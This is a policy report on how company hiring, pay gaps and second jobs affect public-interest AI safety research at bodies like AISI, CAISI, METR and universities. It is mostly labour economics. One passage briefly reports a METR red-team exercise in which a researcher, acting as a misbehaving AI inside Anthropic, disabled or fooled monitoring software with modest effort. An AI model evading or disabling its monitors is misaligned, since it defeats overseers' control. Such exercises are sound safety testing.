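# How private-sector employment affects public-interest AI safety research

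## What is public-interest AI safety research capacity, and how can private jobs change it?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People could misuse a system, for instance to plan a cyberattack, or a system could act against its developers' intentions. The field has no agreed boundary, but the research areas of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, are a usable list of its topics: cyber misuse; safeguards against misuse; alignment (how reliably a system behaves as its developers intended); control (how people could oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned); autonomy (whether a system could do AI research, copy itself or evade oversight); the influence of AI on people's views; and the resilience of society as AI spreads.

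Private AI developers do a good deal of AI safety research. People in the field call them labs, but this report calls them companies to distinguish them from university laboratories. Public-interest bodies do the rest. These are universities, government institutes and nonprofits whose safety research serves the public rather than a developer. Both hire from the same small pool of people. Research capacity means the amount and quality of safety research, teaching and independent checking that public-interest bodies can do in a given period. The worry that companies reduce this capacity by employing the people it depends on is reasonable but not obviously right, since someone who works for a company for a few years, or for part of the week, may bring something useful back to public-interest work.

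### Who does the work

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its staff test leading models before and after release. They have got AI systems to share instructions for chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up its parent ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. In October the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

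The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help industry develop voluntary standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is also industry's main point of contact within the government and is meant to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

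METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. Its researchers study whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Nearly all of its funding comes from donations, with a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

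Universities also do safety research, and they train researchers whom other organisations hire. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions new hires from leading PhD programmes.

### What capacity consists of

Capacity has at least five parts: researcher time, skill, access to models and computing power, the training of newcomers, and independence. A private job can increase one of these and reduce another, so counting researchers isn't enough to tell whether the public is worse off.

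Time is the easiest to count. METR lists 25 technical staff apart from its leaders, so a single resignation takes away 4% of them.

Research time accomplishes little without skill, and skill in this field goes out of date quickly. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an appeal for donations to METR, explains that AI companies' arguments for the safety of their models are growing more complex and depend increasingly on details of how the companies trained them. An outsider who has not kept up can't tell a good argument from a bad one. METR therefore tries to hire people who might otherwise work at the companies.

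Governments control only part of the access that safety research needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of state-backed computing, but it relies on voluntary agreements with companies for access to their models. CAISI relies on similar agreements, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. In autumn 2026, the British arrangement looked uncertain. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, and a letter in which AISI said that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access,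 and in October the AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Staffing did not cause this uncertainty, and hiring more people would not have allowed AISI to test models it could not access.

Changes in how many newcomers are trained are slow to show up in any count of researchers. When a supervisor leaves a university, the field loses little that year, but some years later it lacks the researchers that supervisor would have trained.

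Independence is the freedom to choose a research question and to publish an unwelcome answer. Governments can threaten it, as companies can. According to ABC News, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that someone could now alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money.

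These parts depend on one another. Skilled people can do little independent checking if they have no model to test or may not publish their findings, so the same resignation can reduce capacity much more at one organization than at another. METR says a shortage of excellent new researchers and engineers is the main constraint on doing more and better research. At CAISI in late 2026, adding one researcher would not by itself have restored publication.

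### How private jobs act on the parts

Exit, a move from a public-interest body to a full-time company job, is the most obvious way private jobs reduce public-interest research capacity. The body loses the researcher's time and skill, and a university also loses a teacher. But people leave public bodies for other reasons too, so attributing every departure to company pay would overstate the companies' effect. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned after the July reshuffle that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. ABC News reports that officials hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months.

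Under dual affiliation, a researcher holds posts at both a public-interest body and a company. The public-interest body keeps the researcher but loses some of their working hours, and how many it loses is an empirical question.

Private jobs can also raise the pay of researchers who never take one, so that a public-interest budget employs fewer people. A body with £10 million a year for salaries can employ 100 researchers at £100,000 each. If company offers push the going rate up to £125,000, the same budget pays for 80, and the body loses a fifth of its researcher time even if none of the missing twenty went to a company. The size of this effect depends on the pay premium, the extra that a company pays for a similar person. elizabethbarnes reports that fundraising limits recruitment at METR to some degree, especially as company pay rises sharply. Because this report was part of an appeal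 for donations, which gives a reason to stress the point, it is decent evidence that the pressure exists but poor evidence of its size.

Private jobs can also change which topics researchers study. A researcher who works part-time at a company, or hopes to work there one day, may drift toward questions that interest companies and methods that require a company's unreleased models. Even if the researcher spends as many hours on public-interest research as before, the public loses if they neglect a question that no company has much reason to study, such as which of two rivals has weaker safeguards. This effect is plausible but hard to observe, because the evidence would mainly be missing papers.

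A conflict of interest arises when a researcher's income, shares or prospects depend on the company whose systems they judge. A second job can obviously create one, but companies can also influence people they don't employ. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and they could withdraw silently before approving any of it for release. METR says its reliance on good working relationships shaped these terms and gave it a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases, its staff left out an unflattering claim that they judged neither solidly defensible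 nor particularly relevant, and they tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but its experience shows that a public-interest body could forbid all second jobs and still depend on the companies for access to the models it studies.

People who move from companies to public institutions also bring skills with them. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before the government appointed her vice-chair of AISI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their company experience is very likely of some use to AISI, which tests the companies' models, though nobody can observe what the institute would be like if they had spent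 their whole careers in public service.

Access is a more doubtful benefit of private jobs, because an organisation can sometimes get it without anyone changing jobs. METR reports that one of its researchers spent some weeks inside Anthropic, as part of METR's own work, playing the role of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Inside knowledge counts in favour of private jobs only to the extent that a visit like this one, or a secondment (a temporary posting with a right to return), could not have supplied it.

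Company jobs can also help financially. They can cover part of an income that the public body would otherwise have to pay, and well-paid company staff can donate. According to elizabethbarnes, METR was once open to gifts from individual company employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. To stay independent, it gives up donations that could have paid for researcher time.

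### A break-even rule for second posts

Suppose a researcher at a public-interest body asks to take a second post at a company. The rule below gives a first answer to whether the body should agree if it considers only its own capacity. The rule is this report's own illustration and is not taken from any study.

Count the researcher's full-time output for the public body as 1, and let

- *s* be the share of their time that the researcher would keep for the public body,
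- *g* be the change in productivity per hour, where 1 means no change,
- *q* be the chance that the researcher would leave entirely if the body forbade the second post.

If the body says yes, it gets *s* × *g*. If it says no, the researcher either leaves, with probability *q*, and produces nothing for it, or stays, with probability 1 − *q*, and produces 1. On average a refusal therefore yields 1 − *q*. Permission raises capacity when

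*s* × *g* > 1 − *q*.

When *g* = 1, a researcher who keeps 20% of their time adds capacity only if *q* exceeds 80%, so the body has to be fairly sure that it would otherwise lose the person altogether. For a researcher who keeps 80%, *q* only has to exceed 20%.

Company colleagues and tools might make each hour of public-interest work more productive, but constant switching between two jobs, or limits on what the researcher may publish, would make it less productive. The table gives the value that *q* has to exceed in each case.

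| Share of time kept (*s*) | *g* = 0.8 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% | 20% | permission always pays |

In the top row, even a 50% gain per hour moves the threshold by only ten points, because a researcher who keeps one day a week has too few public hours for better hours to make up the loss. The case for permission therefore depends almost entirely on *q*, which is hard to estimate. The body never sees what the researcher would have done if it had given the other answer, and the researcher has a motive to make the threat of leaving sound serious.

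The rule also treats a departure as a total loss, although the body may hire someone else. Suppose that a replacement would do half as much as the person who left. Refusal then yields 1 − *q*/2. With *g* = 1, the threshold for the researcher who keeps 80% rises from 20% to 40%, and for the one who keeps 20% no value of *q* is high enough. The original thresholds apply again if the body pays the dual-affiliated researcher only for the hours they keep, and can spend the rest of the salary on a part-time hire who is as good per hour as the full-time replacement would be. This isn't possible when a professor keeps a whole chair while working four days a week at a company, because nobody else can be hired into the post.

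The sum does not count students separately because *s* combines all public work. A researcher on half time might keep writing papers but stop taking on doctoral students, and the body's measured output would not fall for years.

Independence doesn't scale with hours. Someone who works one day a week at a company and owns shares in it has a high *s* under the rule, 80%, but may still be the wrong person to review that company's models. For work unrelated to the company, the same job might do no harm.

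The last omission concerns people who would never have left. A rule about one researcher is easy to misapply to a policy, because a policy also changes what other researchers do. Suppose a body has twenty researchers, two of whom would certainly leave if it banned second posts, and everyone who takes a second post keeps half their time for the body, with *g* = 1. Under a ban, the body has 18 researchers' worth of output. If it allows second posts and only those two take them, it has 19. If four colleagues who would have stayed anyway also take second posts, it has 17. For a policy, then, *q* has to be the average over everyone who would take a second post if the body allowed it. Here that average is one in three, below the 50% that the rule requires, even though *q* was 100% for the two researchers who prompted the policy.

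## How large is the pay gap, and how far does it decide who leaves?

AI companies pay researchers more than universities do, but the size of the gap depends on which researchers one compares. Among the best-paid AI researchers in the United States, the gap was about $1.5 million a year in 2021. For a typical man in the field, it was closer to $65,000 a year over the 2010s. Either amount might persuade someone to leave, but the companies that pay most also tend to have the most computing power and the newest models, so a large pay gap and many departures don't by themselves show that researchers leave for the money.

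### The Census study

The most detailed figures come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It tracks 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021 by matching names and workplaces from a database of academic publications to confidential Census Bureau records of what each employer paid each worker every quarter. It counts people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI, or in a neighbouring subject such as machine learning or computer vision, than in any other field. Earlier work relied mostly on surveys or publication records. A researcher who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from publication records but stays in payroll records.

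The earnings data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the bidding for researchers that followed. They include income from vested shares and exercised stock options, but not the value of unexercised options or any later gain on shares, so they understate company pay at the top. They also omit most consulting income. The data do not separate safety researchers from other AI researchers. If safety researchers care less about money than other AI researchers, or have fewer company jobs to choose from, as they might, the averages would be a poor guide to them.

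The paper defines "industry" as every employer except universities, colleges and similar schools, so a hospital counts, and so would METR. If a professor left a university to evaluate models at METR, the data would show a loss to industry, although public-interest safety research would have lost nobody.

### The gap at the top and in the middle

The table gives yearly earnings in 2015 dollars. The averages are geometric means, which give very large salaries less weight than ordinary averages do. Only the top 1% earn more than the 99th percentile. The last column is calculated from the other two.

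| AI researchers | Academia | Industry | Industry pays more by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, average, 2001–2010 | $99,000 | $120,000 | 21% |
| Men, average, 2011–2021 | $93,000 | $158,000 | 70% |
| Women, average, 2001–2010 | $79,000 | $88,000 | 11% |
| Women, average, 2011–2021 | $77,000 | $113,000 | 47% |
| 99th percentile, 2001 | $301,000 | $595,000 | 98% |
| 99th percentile, 2021 | $392,000 | $1.94 million | 395% |

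The pay gap at the top grew fivefold in twenty years, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the same gap among scientists of all kinds grew by 75%.

The gap between average industry and academic pay widened partly because academic pay fell. Average earnings of academic AI researchers rose from $73,000 to $87,000, but fell 22% after adjusting for inflation. Pay for academic scientists in general hardly changed, and Akcigit and colleagues think the fall in AI probably reflects a growing share of doctoral students and adjunct teachers, who earn little. If so, the 22% fall doesn't measure the change in professors' pay, and some of the gap is between students and employees.

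The pay premium is the difference in pay between *similar* people, and none of these rows measures it. The people at the top of the company scale may differ from those at the top of the university scale, in which case some of the difference comes from who joined each group rather than where they work (a selection effect). Akcigit and colleagues get closer with an event study. They followed AI researchers before and after a move from academia to industry between 2004 and 2018, and compared them with researchers of the same age and field who changed jobs within academia in the same period. Relative to that comparison group, those who went to industry ended up earning 63% more than they had before. The equivalent figure for scientists in general was 23%.

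The best single estimate of the pay premium is 63%, but it is biased in both directions. People who leave probably had unusually good offers, so the figure is too high an estimate of what a colleague who stayed would have gained by leaving. On the other hand, moving within academia often brings a raise too, so the leavers' gain would look larger if they were compared with people who never changed jobs.

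### How many people leave

Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. From the 2010s to the early 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. If nobody returned or joined, a group of 100 would lose about 10 people over five years at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Most moves lasted, as about 70% of those who left were in industry within the following five years.

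Younger people left more often. Among academic AI researchers under 40, the yearly rate rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

Some of these exits are graduations. A doctoral student who has published a paper and draws a university salary counts as an academic AI researcher, so one who graduates and joins Google counts as an exit. Students have probably become a larger share of the field, so the exit rate could have risen somewhat even if professors were no more likely to leave. The paper does not give a separate rate for professors.

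Graduates who leave are a different kind of loss, because universities always expected most of them to leave. Universities' capacity depends on how many stay to do research and teach the next class. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on how AI companies are hollowing out universities, cites figures from Stanford's *AI Index Report*. In 2011, companies and academia each took about 41% of new AI PhDs. By 2022, companies took 71% and academia 20%. Academia's share had roughly halved, but it would still have gained about as many new researchers as before if the number of graduates had doubled over the same period.

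These rates also matter for the break-even rule for second posts, which depends on the chance that a researcher would leave if the public body refused. Yearly rates of 3.4% and 6.6% are both far below the rule's thresholds, but they are averages over everyone, including people no company has approached. A researcher who asks to take a company post already has an offer, or expects one, and is surely more likely to leave.

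### Pay and hiring since 2021

Most evidence on pay after 2021 comes from press reports of striking cases. In the most extreme case, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions this offer at the start of its argument against such pay. The researcher had co-founded a start-up that trains AI agents to use computers. The offer is not a reliable guide to what a safety researcher can earn.

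Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of an AI policy newsletter, gives a more ordinary comparison. In it, Celia Ford writes that the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, depending on the subject, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. She compares a beginner with mid-career professors, so the gap at equal seniority is presumably wider. These figures apply most directly to research on AI's effects on society. Technical safety researchers could earn more, both at companies and at public-interest bodies.

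Shares can matter more than salary. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) estimates that an employee who received $100,000 of Anthropic shares in 2023 would have held about $23 million in August 2026, on paper and before dilution and limits on selling. Even for people who joined in late 2025, shares rose fivefold. These gains were not part of the original offers, and someone who joins now may see nothing like them. But recruits who saw earlier employees grow rich may expect similar gains, and a university has nothing comparable to offer. The gains could also help public-interest bodies later, since a person with $23 million can afford to work for a university.

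The Atlantic found more than 80 current and former professors working at four AI companies in July 2026, according to TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary, and observers think the true number is higher. The count includes people regardless of when they were hired, so it cannot be converted into a yearly rate and compared with the Census figures.

The Information reported the same month that departures of well-known professors had sped up during 2026. According to a Chinese account of that report (张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*), Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who have gone to companies on sabbatical to stay there. The Census finding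 that about 70% of earlier leavers remained in industry makes this plausible, though professors on sabbatical still have a job to return to.

When a company hires someone to work on safety, public-interest safety research does not always lose a researcher. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that, minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Toronto lost a leading mathematician, but public-interest safety research lost at most a potential recruit. Ford's argument in Hashim's newsletter that nonprofits and public research lose every expert a company hires is true of public research as a whole, but it exaggerates the loss to safety research.

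### Is pay the reason?

The timing is consistent with pay drawing people out. Top pay at companies began to climb in the early 2010s, after advances in image recognition made AI research commercially valuable, and more people left as pay rose. But computing power became more important over the same years, and companies had far more of it, which could also explain the departures. Separating the two effects would require a case where one changed without the other, such as a university raising salaries without buying new machines. Akcigit and colleagues measure what people earned after they moved, which cannot show whether they would have stayed for the same money.

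Where people went is a little more informative. Among academics under 40, the yearly rate of moves to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 staff rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed at 2.6%. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Transformers improve a great deal with more data and computing power, so one would expect researchers who wanted to work with them at scale to go to the firms with the most computers. Akcigit and colleagues interpret the shift this way.

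I would not rely heavily on that reading, because large established firms also pay well, so people following money would produce the same shift. The 20-year age limit is also a problem. Google began in 1998, and if the Census records date it from then, some of the increase may come from Google entering the category in 2018 rather than from a change in where researchers went. Facebook, which began in 2004, would fall outside the category throughout, despite its wealth and computing power.

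Researchers often mention resources. According to 爱范儿, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, said when she joined Google DeepMind that she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. Her statement is second-hand, but it is one of the few stated reasons from someone working on safety. Gonzalez says that after having a company's research resources, it would be very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who have very limited equipment.

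Early access to new models may also draw researchers to companies. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write that company researchers use models months before the public does. Both are academics, at Stanford and the University of Texas, who stayed out of the companies, so they have no need to justify a move to one. Ford, too, thinks access may tempt people more than money.

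Such statements should be treated with some caution, because needing better computers is a more comfortable reason to give former colleagues than wanting more money. They are still plausible, because a safety researcher who wants to know whether the most capable model deceives its users can't find out from an older one, and a higher university salary wouldn't change that.

Moves between companies also suggest that researchers consider more than pay. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence team, and several left soon afterwards, according to Exame. Researchers told reporters that they cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, saying that the role was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused position, according to Axios'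 *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She then reportedly rejoined OpenAI. But people choosing between two companies can expect high pay from both, so it's unsurprising that they decide on other grounds. A professor considering a first move out of a university faces a much larger difference in pay.

Pay may also matter more now than later. Exame reports that some researchers fear they will lose bargaining power as AI systems automate part of their work, and are hurrying to secure their finances before that happens. Such a researcher might prefer public-interest work but still take a company job, because the high salary may not be on offer in ten years, when university posts probably still will be.

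Colleagues also affect who leaves. A company can assign hundreds of engineers to a researcher's idea, whereas a professor usually has a group of students. Each departure also makes the university a slightly worse place to work for those who remain. Higher pay may have started the departures, but they might now continue for a while even if the pay gap closed.

### How much is freedom to publish worth?

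Public-interest bodies can offer researchers the freedom to publish, which many companies restrict. If researchers value that freedom enough, a university can keep them while paying less.

It is hard to tell from salaries alone how much scientists value research freedom. The strongest scientists tend to get both good pay and freedom, so in a simple comparison freedom doesn't seem to lower pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by studying biologists with doctorates who had received several job offers, and comparing the offers each one received. Employers that gave a scientist more room for science, including permission to publish, offered lower pay. Sanders and Schneier estimate that company research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20% less than similar jobs that forbid it.

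Suppose a university pays 100 and a company, following the Census estimate, pays 163. If a researcher would give up 20% of the company salary for the freedom to publish, the university has to pay about 130 to keep them, a raise of 30% instead of 63%. Freedom to publish therefore closes about half of the gap. At the 99th percentile, companies paid almost five times as much as universities in 2021, so even after the same 20% discount, the company salary would be worth almost four times the university's.

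Even this may overstate how well universities can compete. *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed doctoral students in science and engineering and found wide variation in how much extra pay they would want to accept a company job that didn't let them publish. Some wanted a good deal more, while others wanted little or nothing. The second group would probably leave universities first. If so, freedom to publish would mainly help universities keep the people who were least likely to leave, and would do little to win back those who had left.

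For safety researchers, the advantage of a public-interest body in freedom to publish may be smaller still. TuttoTech reports that what AI companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than the capabilities of their most advanced models. If so, a safety researcher gives up less freedom by joining a company than a researcher who designs new models would. The freedom to publish findings that embarrass the company remains distinctive to public-interest bodies, but neither study estimated its monetary value.

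### Should public science match company pay?

Sanders and Schneier, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, argue that universities and mission-driven research bodies should not try to match company pay. In their view, companies pay enormous sums because they believe in lone geniuses who achieve ten times as much as anyone else, whereas most important science is done by teams. They point to the thousand-strong collaborations behind discoveries such as gravitational waves, and to a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger teams had more impact. They add that an institution outlasts any one member. They want universities to raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs, limit pay growth for prominent professors, and offer rewards that companies can't, such as protection from political and commercial pressure, and promotion for people who advise governments or maintain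 public software.

Matching the highest company salaries would retain few people for the money. CAISI's entire yearly allocation of $10 million would cover the $1.5 million pay gap for fewer than seven people. For the cost of closing that gap for one person, a university could give 100 junior researchers a raise of $15,000 each. If those researchers would otherwise leave at the 6.6% rate for academics under 40, about seven would go each year, and the raises would need to persuade only one of them to stay to retain as many people as matching the top researcher's offer.

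The argument that science is a team effort is less convincing. Larger teams may have more impact because important problems attract more money and more people, and a large team still needs members with the right expertise. METR's trouble in recruiting suggests that the expertise needed to check frontier models independently is scarce.

Equal pay is also poorly targeted. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 model built on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The researchers most likely to leave are therefore both young and unusually successful. A raise for every junior researcher would reach them, but most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. $15,000 is also less than a quarter of the average pay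 gap for men in the 2010s.

In effect, their proposal is to compete on pay lower down the scale, and I think that is largely right. Public-interest bodies cannot outbid companies for the most famous researchers, but with determination they could afford the average premium, particularly for people who value their freedom. Universities would have to find this money at a time when, as Sanders and Schneier acknowledge, American institutions are losing federal funds on a massive scale. Extra pay would also have little effect on a researcher like Dragan, whose stated reason for moving was that the work needed data and computing power.

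## What happens to open research and teaching when researchers move to companies?

AI researchers who leave a university for a company publish roughly a third as much as they would otherwise be expected to. The effect on others varies. Department colleagues may lose nothing, regular co-authors lose a little, and students who arrive after the departure seem to miss some of the training they would have had. Most of the evidence is about AI researchers in general, the rest comes from other sciences, and none of it is specific to safety researchers.

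### What leavers publish

Akcigit and colleagues tracked papers and patents with the same event study they used to estimate the 63% rise in pay, again comparing people who left for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. They included only those leaving for industry who had spent the previous four years in academia and then stayed in industry for at least four, so the results don't cover people who came back after a year or two.

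Akcigit and colleagues compared each researcher's output with that person's own output two years before the move. They left out the year just before the move because people may let their work slide while they look for a job. The estimate is the change among researchers who left for companies minus the change among those who switched universities. If the leavers wrote half as many papers as before while the others wrote as many as before, the estimate would be a fall of 50%.

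In the year of the move, the number of papers published by researchers who moved to companies fell by about a quarter relative to the comparison group. A year later the drop was about half, and by the third year it was about 64%. The chance that these researchers published anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. Akcigit and colleagues call this a fall of one third, but it is nearly half of the 65% starting level they report.

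Patents rose by 530%, but from a low base. Researchers who moved to companies had been writing 2.09 papers and obtaining 0.06 patents a year. The 64% fall in papers therefore amounts to about 1.3 a year and the rise in patents to about 0.3, so open science lost about four papers for each extra patent. The patent estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval puts the new rate anywhere from roughly double to eighteen times the old one, whereas the interval for the fall in papers is 57% to 71%. A patent does disclose how an invention works, but a company applies for one to stop others from using the invention.

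People who change jobs may be more ambitious or less happy than people who stay, and moving takes time away from research. Comparing researchers who moved to companies with other movers controls for these effects, because both groups changed jobs. Comparing each person's later output with their own earlier record also controls for lasting differences in talent.

Comparing the two groups doesn't account for a change of plan. Someone who has grown tired of writing papers may choose a company for that reason, and would have published less at a university too. Some of the 64% would then be a selection effect. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the move, which is somewhat reassuring, but a person who intends to stop publishing can easily wait until the new job begins.

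Before moving, people who switched universities had also been writing more papers than the leavers, 3.39 a year compared with 2.09. The estimate is relative, so part of it may reflect growth that leavers missed. If a new university post tends to raise output, leavers would fall behind even if they wrote as much as before.

About 70% of researchers who move to industry stay there, so the drop in their publication rate probably lasts for most of them. If the other 30% immediately returned to their old rate, the average long-run drop across everyone who moved would be about 45%.

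Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern in separate data. Their discussion paper, *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, has not been peer reviewed. They matched researchers who had published computer science conference papers to the job histories on their online professional profiles. They then compared those who moved to one of six large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) with those who moved into tenure-track university posts, which can become permanent. Five years later, the company group's output had fallen by 57% relative to the tenure-track group. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for the rest of computer science.

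Safety research falls on both sides of that split. Alignment work would mostly appear at AI conferences, but much work on cyber misuse would appear in cybersecurity, which Miserocchi and colleagues count among the other areas.

Unlike Akcigit and colleagues, Miserocchi and colleagues found that the groups had begun to diverge before the move. People about to join a top company had been publishing more and more, especially in AI. The 57% estimate is too high if they were publishing more to attract recruiters, since the peak would then have been temporary, and too low if their output would have kept rising at a university. Miserocchi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and do not choose between them.

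They also estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science, go unwritten or unpublished because researchers choose top companies over academic posts. These estimates deserve less weight than the percentages because they are based on the assumption that everyone who joined a top company could otherwise have had a tenure-track post. Universities may not have had that many posts. A researcher who turns down a professorship also leaves it open for someone else, who will write papers too.

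The pattern extends beyond computer science. In *Commercializing Science*, Toole and Czarnitzki (2010) compared American life scientists who founded or joined companies with randomly chosen academic peers. The scientists' academic research suffered, and Toole and Czarnitzki judged the total loss to non-profit research large enough to matter. Randomly chosen peers are a weaker comparison group than other scientists who changed jobs, though, because scientists who found companies are not a random sample of the profession.

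All of these figures count papers, so they don't measure how much each paper contributes to safety. A researcher who used to write three minor papers a year and now writes one showing how to catch a frontier model deceiving its users would appear in the data as a 67% loss. If a researcher discovers a serious flaw in a company's model but isn't allowed to publish it, the data would show the loss of only one paper. Companies also publish some safety work, so the fall in publications could be smaller for safety researchers than for the average AI researcher.

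### Who leaves, and how good their later work is

The loss matters more because companies tend to hire researchers whose work is influential. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that AI researchers were more likely to leave for industry if other scientists cited their work heavily, or if they worked on deep learning, which uses the large neural networks that today's AI systems depend on. After the move, their citations rose at first, then slowly declined the longer they stayed.

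Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to move to companies. The later work of those who moved tended to be less novel and have less impact.

Lower novelty is a loss if it means that people who used to open up new questions have stopped doing so. But novelty is a poor measure of how useful safety research is. The public needs someone to repeat known tests on each new model, even though that work is unoriginal.

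The evidence on impact conflicts. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined a top company became about 10 percentage points less likely to produce any work that others cited. They also became more likely to write an AI paper among the most cited tenth, but their highly cited work in other areas became rarer. Timing might reconcile these results with the decline that Jurowetzki and colleagues report. Miserocchi and colleagues follow people for only five years after the move and count only the citations a paper receives in its first three years, so they might capture an early rise in impact and miss a later decline. Papers from Google also get a lot of attention, which citations partly reflect.

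Companies find researchers partly through their open publications. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, releases both accepted and rejected papers, along with the reviewers' scores. Miserocchi and colleagues used these records to compare authors whose first submission was accepted with similar authors whose equally well-rated paper was rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest among students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years, compared with about 2 points among established academics.

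The lasting increase came almost entirely from men. For women who were students or postdocs, acceptance instead raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 percentage points within two years. So a published paper can help a university or a company recruit, and companies can find the same candidates as a public-interest body that hires based on publications.

### Colleagues and co-authors

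A researcher's departure may also hurt their former colleagues' work. This effect is hard to measure because whatever prompted the departure may also have affected the colleagues. If a professor leaves because the department is in decline, for example, the colleagues' output would have fallen anyway. Two well-known studies avoid this problem by examining losses unrelated to how the research was going.

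*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After their deaths, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) studied the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities in 1933. Some physics, chemistry and mathematics departments lost several of their best people, while others lost nobody. The study found no evidence that losing colleagues, even very good ones, made the scientists who stayed less productive.

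Both results can be right, because co-authors and department colleagues are mostly different people. A co-author depends on the star's ideas and skills and may live on another continent. A department colleague may work on an unrelated topic and share little with the star except office space and a budget. This fits what Azoulay and colleagues found when stars died. The loss to a co-author depended much more on how close their research was to the star's than on whether the two worked in the same place.

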